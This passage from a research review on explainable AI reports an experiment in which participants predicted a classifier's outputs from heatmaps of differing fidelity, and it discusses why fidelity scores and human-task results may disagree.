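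The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, came from Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. The researchers assigned them to the groups at random. They made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, with heatmaps throughout. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows their accuracy in the second set and how many could afterwards describe the pattern that separated the classes:

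| Overlap with the true stretch | Mean accuracy | Described the pattern correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 |

Lower overlap caused lower accuracy. Compared with perfect heatmaps (100% overlap), accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% overlap and 16.5 points lower at 55%, and both differences were significant. At 85% overlap, accuracy was 6.6 points lower, but this result was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

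Accuracy fell by 6.6 points when overlap dropped from 100% to 85%, by 8.1 points from 85% to 70%, and by only 1.9 points from 70% to 55%. For the last step, the researchers could rule out a fall of 10 points or more. They see this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors in the heatmap make no difference. A steady decline that stops at chance would fit these results just as well, because people at 70% overlap were already only 4.4 points above the 50% expected from guessing. An easier task, in which people still did well at 70% overlap, could show whether there is a real threshold.

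The averages also do not show the split between participants. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Poorer heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

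Participants who could predict the AI did not always describe its rule correctly. Of the 23 high scorers who saw perfect heatmaps, 12 described the pattern correctly, 9 described a wrong one and 2 reported none. Some may have learned the rule but struggled to put it into words, since "a bump in the highlighted part" isn't an obvious thing to write. Others may have learned to associate shapes with classes without forming an explicit rule. Across all four groups, 23 people mentioned only the heatmap and not the curve beneath it.

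Participants also rated the explanations on five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. With perfect heatmaps, the correlations between these ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. At lower overlap, most correlations were close to zero. At 70% overlap, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they could barely predict it.

Low scores explain part of the drop in correlation, because ratings can't track differences in accuracy if nearly everyone is guessing. They don't fully explain the result at 85%, where accuracy still varied widely but most of the correlations had already disappeared. Baer and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, and with about fifty people per group, some of the differences could be due to chance. If the result holds up, ratings would be least informative when an explanation is wrong and a developer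 most needs a warning.

The experiment has two other important limits. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. Overlap with a known region also differs from a deletion score. Nobody knows where real explanation methods would fall on the scale from 55% to 100%, or whether a better deletion score would correspond to more overlap.

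### What a weak correlation means

When a fidelity score and human results disagree, the score may be wrong, or performance on the human task may not depend on fidelity. The score and the task may also measure different things, or the explanation methods may differ too little in fidelity for people to notice. More than one of these can be true of the same study.

The scores are open to doubt in principle, since deletion fails even for a simple classifier that needs only one of two words. Biessmann and Refiano's score was especially unreliable because their network barely worked. But none of these correlational studies checked a fidelity score against a model's known reasons, so none can show how much of the disagreement came from errors in the score. This question hardly applies to Nguyen and colleagues or Schuff and colleagues, whose scores measured agreement with human annotators.

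The most likely explanation of Nguyen and colleagues' results is that their human task was insensitive, since people did as well with heatmaps made without the classifier. That doesn't explain the results of the wolf task, in which some methods helped people far more than others. Baer and colleagues' participants also responded to fidelity, probably because people can't easily tell which bumps in a jagged curve matter, whereas they can recognise a dog without a heatmap.

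Small differences between methods are harder to rule out. Baer and colleagues tested about fifty people per group and still couldn't tell whether a 15-point loss of overlap mattered. Colin and colleagues had about thirty people per method, so they could easily have missed the effect of a small difference in fidelity. But if their methods were almost equally faithful, some other property of the heatmaps must explain why Grad-CAM helped so much more than plain gradients in the wolf task.

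The evidence therefore suggests most clearly that fidelity and usefulness are different properties. More than half of Baer and colleagues' participants scored below 80% with perfect heatmaps, so a faithful explanation can be of little use to many people. The results with masked faces suggest that an unfaithful explanation may also be useful, because people did best with a method that preserves outlines regardless of what the network has learned. A developer who chose explanations by human accuracy alone would have picked that method. A weak correlation is a reason to measure both properties, not to replace fidelity scores with human results.

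Researchers could separate the remaining possibilities by using a model that anyone can read, such as a logistic regression on word counts. They would show people the model's true word weights and versions with controlled amounts of error, all in the same format, and ask them to predict the model's outputs. They would also calculate a deletion score for each version. If the score didn't worsen as the errors grew, the score would be faulty. If the score worsened but people's predictions didn't, either the task would be insensitive or the explanations would be too hard to use. Showing the same weights in a clearer format would help determine which.
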